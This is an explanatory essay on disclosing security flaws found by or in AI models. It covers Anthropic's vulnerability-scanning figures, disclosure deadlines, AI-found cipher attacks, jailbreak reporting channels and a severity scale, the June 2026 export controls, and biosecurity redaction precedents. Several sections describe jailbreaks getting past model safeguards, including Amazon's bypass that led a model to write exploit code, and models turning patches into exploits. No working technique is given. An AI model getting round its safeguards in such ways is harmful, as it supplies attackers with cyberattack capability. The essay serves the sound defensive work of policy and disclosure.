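In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing. About 50 partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release publicly, to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteer maintainers. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical.

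The repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and it had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Part of the gap arose because most of the 90-day deadlines were still far off, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

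Later figures cover flaws of every severity. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the first totals from Anthropic's public dashboard into a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
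| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total was lower than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports described the same flaws. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, which means many had at least seen the problem.

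Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Coordinated disclosure consists largely of handing flaws over from the finder to a volunteer maintainer. These companies avoid that handover, which Anthropic says accounts for much of the difference.

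The increase also appears outside Anthropic's reports. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large software organisations had entered in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws. The total for June 2026 was more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly account for some of the rise, but more people may also have started looking for flaws.

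### Whether 90 days is now too long

Himanshu Anand (2026), a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* that the 90-day window worked only because flaws were hard to find and exploits were even harder to write. Anand thinks researchers should set shorter deadlines and software makers should drop other work to fix a critical flaw as soon as they hear of it. Anand bases this argument on three experiences from the spring of 2026, which The Decoder describes.

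In one case, Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free. Ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. If that many honest people found it, others may have found it and kept quiet. In another case, Anand downloaded a new patch for React, a widely used tool for building websites, and asked a language model to help turn the changes into an exploit. This took 30 minutes, whereas experienced specialists used to need days.

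The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and agreed on a five-day embargo with its distributors. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

These are only three incidents. Anand has also worked in computer security for more than ten years, so a beginner might have needed longer than 30 minutes. But other evidence supports the general point. VulnCheck, a security company, found several flaws on Anthropic's list that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. Another company, AISLE, had found and fixed one in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* also says that models are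 very good at turning patches into exploits.

The React exploit casts doubt on the 30 days after the patch, when the details are supposed to stay private while users update. It has little to do with the 90 days, because Anand could not have written it that way before the patch came out. AI has lowered C₀ in the attacker's calculation, and the only remedy is for people to install patches faster. The online shop incident is relevant to the 90 days, because keeping a flaw private protects users less if many people can find it.

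Project Zero had made that argument long before. It introduced disclosure deadlines partly because attackers kept finding the same flaws as its researchers, so the flaws were never fully secret. If this now happens more often, the same reasoning favours a shorter deadline, provided that a patch is released before it expires.

A short deadline can mean publishing unpatched flaws. Google Project Zero argues that this does little harm in the short term, because its reports usually cover only one step of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could have found another way in. It also has to publish very few unpatched flaws. AI undermines both parts of this defence. A model can supply some of the missing skill, so people who could not have used the details before may now be able to. And while Project Zero published 95 unpatched flaws in about a decade, Anthropic was waiting for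 patches to nearly 4,500 in November 2026. Many of those may be minor or invalid, but a strict deadline could still make far more unpatched flaws public than Project Zero has.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the standard disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Flaws already under attack have a seven-day deadline. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details.

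OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable for publishing a flaw. OpenAI usually publishes only with the software maker's permission, although it may go ahead if, for example, the maker does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI reasoned that its models would find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. The policy is easier on overloaded volunteers who maintain software, but Google's researchers abandoned a similar arrangement because so many makers took months.

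Anthropic tries to make its shorter deadline easier on maintainers by agreeing a pace with any project before sending it a large number of reports, so that hundreds of deadlines don't expire at once. Some flaws therefore wait before the 30 days begin, and in that time maintainers don't know about them and can't warn anyone. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings they had reviewed. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. Users may wait much longer than 30 days for a fix or a warning about those flaws.

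Meanwhile, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, the hash helps neither attackers nor defenders.

### Two attacks on ciphers, published in full

Publication deadlines are based on the assumption that someone can write a patch. In the summer of 2026, the AI model Mythos Preview found weaknesses of another kind, in the mathematics of encryption methods. Researchers at Anthropic told the designers of one method, HAWK, in June and shared advance copies of the results with the US government and industry partners. On 28 July they published full papers on HAWK and on a weakened form of the cipher AES, as described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). They also released code demonstrating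 the HAWK attack and, with the AES paper, a record of the model's reasoning when it found the main idea.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had reached the third round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Mythos found a symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on and used it to speed up the search for a secret key. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the security its designers had promised.

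AES protects much of the world's data, and its most common form uses ten rounds of scrambling. Mythos attacked a version with only seven. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but is still impractical. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, the attacker would first have to get someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing with the same secret key, and then perform about 2⁸⁹ operations.

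Full publication was easy to justify, because neither attack put existing users at risk. Nobody had deployed HAWK. NIST runs its competition in public so that people will find such weaknesses before anyone depends on the winners. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers had broken one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Keeping the HAWK attack secret might have allowed a weak scheme to become a standard. Longer keys would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction, and according to Cryptography Engineering, NIST will now very likely reject it.

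Publication also let outsiders check the work. Anyone can run the HAWK attack code against a deliberately weak version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so people have to check the argument on paper. Two Anthropic researchers who don't specialize in cryptography took nearly a month to become confident in it. Anthropic has also announced a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Anthropic is more confident that this attack works because it can be run, but wants to establish details such as how much encrypted data it needs before publishing the full results.

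The papers could still help attackers indirectly. They show that a model can find new weaknesses with little human guidance for about $100,000 in computing costs, and they include some of the prompts. Cryptography Engineering observes that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of familiar tools. Someone with a similar model could try the same approach on other ciphers, many of which have had much less scrutiny than AES. But cipher designers also learn from the papers, and Cryptography Engineering considers this an ideal time for them to do so. The world is replacing older public-key encryption with methods that should resist quantum computers, and a weak method is easier to discard before people adopt it.

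None of this reasoning would apply to a practical attack on a widely used cipher, because no single maker could repair it. Thousands of organisations would have to replace the cipher, sometimes inside hardware, and NIST's effort to choose quantum-resistant methods has already taken nearly ten years. An embargo long enough to allow the replacement would have to include many people. Project Zero generally avoids sharing its reports beyond the maker because it has seen wider embargoes lead to leaks and slower patches. Anthropic has asked universities, governments and companies to help work out what researchers should do in such a case.

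## Reporting flaws in AI models

A flaw in an AI model, like a break in a widely used cipher, may be impossible for any single company to repair. Many of these flaws are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Others cause a model to leak private data or produce biased results, such as racial bias in reading medical scans. Researchers have tried to borrow the software procedure of reporting flaws privately before publishing them, but it needs a good deal of adapting.

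### Why the software procedure fits badly

Unlike many software flaws, a jailbreak may have no complete fix. A developer can usually block the reported technique, but variations may still work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful tasks. It aimed instead to make these jailbreaks so slow and costly to use that it could catch people before they used them on a large scale. Blocking more requests also means refusing more harmless ones, so a fix can make the model less useful.

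A researcher who finds a software flaw can wait for a patch before publishing, but one who finds a jailbreak may not know when it has been fixed. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer can change it without telling anyone. Developers also need to know which version the tester used and how the tester reached it, for instance through another company's product. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), most reporting forms have no set place for anything beyond the model's name.

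The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and other companies build those models into their own products. A tester who tells only one developer may leave the other companies exposed, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms.

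A developer can correct a closed model for every user at once. With an open-weight model, attackers can keep the flawed copy, so a corrected version doesn't make it safe to publish the flaw the way a software patch does once users have installed it. Keeping the flaw secret also protects users less, because attackers can remove the model's safeguards themselves. A private report is still worthwhile if the flaw also affects closed models, because their developers can act on it.

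### Reports, legal protection and a shared channel

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals made that year by Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors from Stanford and a dozen other institutions. They include a standard report with the details a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. The report comes with rules for testers, who should avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report what they find responsibly.

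They also asked companies to protect testers who follow such rules. Many AI companies' terms forbid outsiders to probe their models, so a tester may risk a lawsuit or lose the account needed for the work. This protection, called a safe harbour, is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. It cannot remove every legal risk. If someone gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material, for example, even keeping the image as evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that few gave any guidance on this.

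Finally, Longpre et al. (2025) proposed a disclosure coordination centre, which would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of known flaws and repairs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to reports by label. Meta might receive every report labelled with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency might receive every report labelled as cybersecurity. But a central collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers.

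### What has changed since 2025

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws in AI models, on 1 July 2026 after consulting 49 experts. It produces one report that a tester can send to several organisations. It has six compulsory questions, whereas the 12 existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields in total. It does not store reports centrally, which reduces the danger of a break-in. At its release, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

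According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the tool connects to CERT, the coordinator for software flaws, among others. CERT's staff can review a report, alert all the affected companies and enter the flaw in the public CVE catalogue. This comes close to the proposed coordination centre, but nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

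In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI companies that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and that users can report bad answers within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the feedback buttons in those products leave no room to describe the method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

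OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Testers must apply and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but these agreements can stop a tester from warning another company whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit the agreements to the prompts and harmful answers. Testers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

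Legal protection for people who report flaws remains uncertain. Longpre and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours in 2026, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing ones may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Developers also have a legal reason to leave a report unanswered, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue them for negligence.

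Companies have made some progress in sharing findings with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to exchange information about jailbreaks. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they exchange. In August 2026 Nvidia and the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted another framework for reporting and analysing AI security incidents together, as Mboizi (2026) describes in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*.

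### Amazon's report and the June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

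Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. The company said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. According to a Politico report cited in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), the government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model first.

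On 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. They gave the company 90 minutes, according to a person familiar with Anthropic. Shortly after five that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had switched off both models for everyone.

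The Trump administration considered the finding much more dangerous than Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, weaker ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. By contrast, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards so quickly, foreign adversaries could too.

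Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own test results, but Moussouris, an outside expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed with the company. Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that nobody could prevent this without making the model worse for defenders. Dozens of security experts made similar points in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, but Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the report. On the narrow question of what Amazon's method unlocked, the evidence favours Anthropic, which named the models it tested, whereas the administration gave no comparable detail for its broader claim.

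Accounts of Anthropic's response also differed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix the problem. Even people who favour some controls criticised the government's process. Senator Mark Warner, for example, asked for clear rules and consistent standards. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review.

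Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests, and reports that it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, much as Moussouris had predicted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

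### What the shutdown does to the incentive to report

A deadline for software flaws puts pressure on a company that is slow to repair them. Whether the June controls worked the same way depends on whose account is right. If Anthropic refused to act, other developers can avoid similar treatment by responding quickly. If it had 90 minutes and no details, it was penalised just for having a kind of flaw that every developer's model probably has. Developers who believe this have a reason to discourage outside testing and to tell officials less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly warned Nolan that the controls could make AI companies less open with the government.

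Testers may hesitate too, because most want the developer to repair a flaw, and few would want to switch off a model that their colleagues and customers use. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched". A competitor, however, might gain by looking for flaws in a rival's model and taking them straight to the government. A tester whom a developer has ignored can now also make a much stronger threat.

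Even a private report to a developer may now reach the government. Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks as part of its closer cooperation with the government. Officials may need to know about dangerous jailbreaks, but some testers will be less willing to report them if they can't predict what the government will do.

The pressure also improved one reporting channel. Anthropic now lets anyone report jailbreaks that get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, without a secrecy agreement. Testers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the shutdown explains why this channel is so much more open than the one for biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is at least as great but Anthropic has faced less outside pressure.

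### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to write a common scale, and Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
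- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Graders can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

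Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets a model to look for flaws in hospital software. Capability gain is scored up to 4, and this invented example uses the same scale for the other criteria. The jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, because it speeds up even experts, although they have to discard some wrong answers. It scores 2 for breadth, because it works on several kinds of flaw but does not help with the rest of an attack. It scores 3 for ease, because it usually works within a few tries. It scores 0 for discoverability, because it took months of specialist work to find and the tester has told only the developer.

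| Criterion | Reported privately | Posted online | Widely available models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | not scored |
| Result | 8 points | 12 points | CJS-0 |

Posting the jailbreak online adds four points to its score, although the technique has not changed. This makes sense as a measure of urgency, but if a company paid testers according to the score, a careful tester would earn less than one who let the technique leak. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, so it avoids this problem for now.

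Adding the scores can also produce an odd ranking. On the example's scale, a public, easy and very broad jailbreak that barely helps attackers could get 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 points. A secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts with a few kinds of attack might get only 4 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 8. Graders could raise the second jailbreak's level but not lower the first one's.

The last column shows how the result depends on what other models can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe, but today it would give attackers nothing new. The score therefore has the same weakness as marginal risk, because both are measured against a baseline that rises as other models improve.

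A shared scale would not by itself have settled the argument in June, because somebody would still have had to decide how much capability Amazon's finding added. Anthropic's tests suggest it added almost none, while the administration's account implies it added a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade jailbreaks, because developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

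## Publishing a finding without its dangerous details

Redaction means publishing a finding without its most dangerous details. For example, a tester might describe a jailbreak in general terms but keep the working prompts secret. Readers learn that the danger exists and roughly how it arises, but attackers don't get the part they need to act on it. In 2011 the US government asked two journals to do this with papers on bird flu. This failed, largely because nobody could work out how to get the missing details to the people who needed them.

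### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely passes from one person to another, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily between people. If it could, governments had good reason to spend more on vaccines and monitoring.

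The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both groups used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research, and each used a different method to produce a virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. It did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's was a modified H5N1 and looked more dangerous.

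Nobody had planned for results like these. An expert panel had reviewed the laboratory safety of such work, but one member, Robert Webster, recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. These concerns emerged in September 2011, when Fouchier presented the findings at a scientific meeting. By the time NIH recognised the problem, specialists at the meeting had heard about part of the work and both groups had submitted their papers, Kawaoka's to *Nature* and Fouchier's to *Science*.

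### The request to leave out the methods

In autumn 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone reproduce the viruses. It also asked the researchers to explain the benefits of the work and their safety precautions. The board's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this recommendation unprecedented.

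Earlier cases had ended more mildly. In 2005 the board reviewed research that had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, which killed 40 to 50 million people, and asked only for more explanation of the benefits. *Science* published its paper on the virus without the suggested changes, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to reject a paper, and that the government should classify any result too dangerous to publish. The same year, another journal delayed a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin while health officials explained their concerns, then published it in July.

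The government had no authority over the journals in 2011 either, but both agreed to wait. They also agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government found a way to share the full details with flu researchers and health officials. This condition was reasonable because one of the main benefits of the research was that it might help people monitoring bird flu learn which mutations to look for. Hiding the mutations from everyone would have removed that benefit.

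In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, announced a 60-day pause in experiments on how H5N1 spreads. They extended it several times, until January 2013. The pause gave governments time to think about future experiments, but it did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

### An access list that nobody could build

Someone first had to decide which details to restrict and who had a legitimate need for them. An organisation then had to store the details, vet applicants for years and penalise anyone who passed the details on. Even honest scientists might reveal them, because they discuss unfinished work at seminars and publish new research that builds on the old. Journals were poorly equipped to run such a system, since their business is distributing papers.

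Other countries also had to agree to withholding the details. An international agreement promises countries that supply flu samples a share of the benefits from research on them. If the United States kept results secret, some of those countries might stop sending samples. The WHO's experts concluded that restricting the results would probably make the world less prepared for a pandemic.

Ordinary scientific research is exempt from American export controls, but it can lose the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A foreign scientist in an American laboratory might then need a licence to learn about a colleague's results.

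When the board met again at the end of March 2012, officials said they had not yet found a workable system for restricted sharing. The Department of Health and Human Services eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for the two papers. The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, because the government already restricts other kinds of information and vets scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens. The H5N1 case shows how hard it is to invent a worldwide system in a few months while two papers await publication, but it doesn't prove that restricted sharing is impossible.

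### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 a WHO meeting recommended publishing both papers in full, once the researchers and health authorities dealt with concerns about safety and public communication. The American board reconsidered in March, after the researchers revised their papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data and methods after some scientific clarifications.

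Fouchier had explained that the modified virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the ferrets caught it through the air. In the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that Fouchier should leave out any further information that would help someone make such a virus.

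Members had also seen unpublished data on how the virus was changing in the wild, which made knowing the mutations seem more useful for monitoring. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the researchers had shown how few changes the circulating viruses needed. Finally, the majority worried that secrecy would damage cooperation with other countries.

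The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as dangerous as the strain it came from and that the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because health authorities could not detect a highly contagious flu virus before it spread, and looking for the laboratory's mutations might distract them from more important ones. Both sides had read the same paper and heard the same classified briefing. The board acknowledged in its later report that such assessments are informed but subjective.

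*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors then announced that they would not consider removing key details from any future paper or showing those details only to selected readers. *Science*'s editors still supported an international system for giving such details to people with a need to know.

The board set out four signs that a flu study might need redaction, delay or limited distribution:

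- The research creates a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines or treatments are inadequate.
- Misuse would require little extra information and only widely available skills or equipment.

One of the four signs might be serious enough on its own to justify withholding details. The third is especially practical because it can supply an end date. Researchers can withhold a detail until a treatment exists and then release it. A team in California tried almost exactly this in 2013.

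### A toxin whose sequence was withheld

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is one of the most poisonous substances known. Barash and Arnon of the California Department of Public Health found what they believed to be a new type in bacteria from a sick infant. They described it in 2013 in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum That Produces Type B and Type H Botulinum Toxins*. Existing antitoxins gave little protection in their tests. After consulting government agencies, Barash and Arnon published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until doctors had an effective treatment.

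This was a much easier case for redaction than H5N1. The sequence came from a single patient's bacteria, so nobody could work it out from the paper. Doctors could learn that an unusual toxin existed without knowing its sequence. Fewer people needed the missing detail, and the condition for releasing it was clear.

But the toxin turned out to be less dangerous than the paper suggested. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, led by Susan Maslanka, reported in 2015 that it was a hybrid with parts resembling two known types. The existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it, and the sequence is now public.

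Withholding the sequence was a sensible response to what Barash and Arnon believed in 2013, and a temporary gap in a public database probably did little harm. But their alarming claim was wrong, because a treatment already existed. Laboratories without the sequence or the bacteria could do little to check the claim, so the redaction made the mistake harder to find.

### American policy since the bird flu papers

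The H5N1 dispute led American officials to look for dangerous research before anyone wrote it up. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded on certain pathogens and toxins for seven types of risky experiment. NIH checked 785 projects and found 10 that qualified. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or end its funding. The government added policies in 2014 and 2017, and combined them in 2024.

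The National Academies agreed in 2017 that acting early is likely to be more effective than acting at publication, because scientists have usually shared much of their work by then. Early review also avoids conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. It strongly limits the government's power to stop people from publishing research the government did not fund, and may limit its power over research it did fund. But early review can miss unexpected results. In 2001, for example, Australian scientists working on pest control made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way.

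In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The suspensions covered 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

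On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier rules with a policy that covers every biological agent instead of a fixed list. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new species, and reviving an extinct agent. If a project might produce such an outcome, an independent body must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

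The government paid for both H5N1 experiments, but the new policy would almost certainly stop it from funding them today. The policy deals much less with publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research and expects authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, adds that the government does not intend to impede publishing. But the definition of serious harm includes information hazards, so a project may need review partly because of what others could learn from it. Researchers whose projects need approval must submit a safety plan, which may require them to notify a journal before submitting a paper.

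Even some supporters of stricter oversight dislike the new policy. According to the article on 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, said it could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

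The policy's effects depend largely on how agencies apply it. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the independent review are in place.

The funding ban does not apply to purely computational research, such as building biological AI models or using them to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The ban does apply once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. For now, researchers who discover something dangerous with AI must largely decide with their journals what to leave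 out of the published paper.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

Urbina and colleagues had to decide how much to publish after they used their drug-design model to generate toxic molecules. Their 2022 article explained the idea and the general kind of software and data, and summarized the results. It named the nerve agent VX, which was already public knowledge, but did not list the new molecules. The team had not looked for ways to make any of the molecules.

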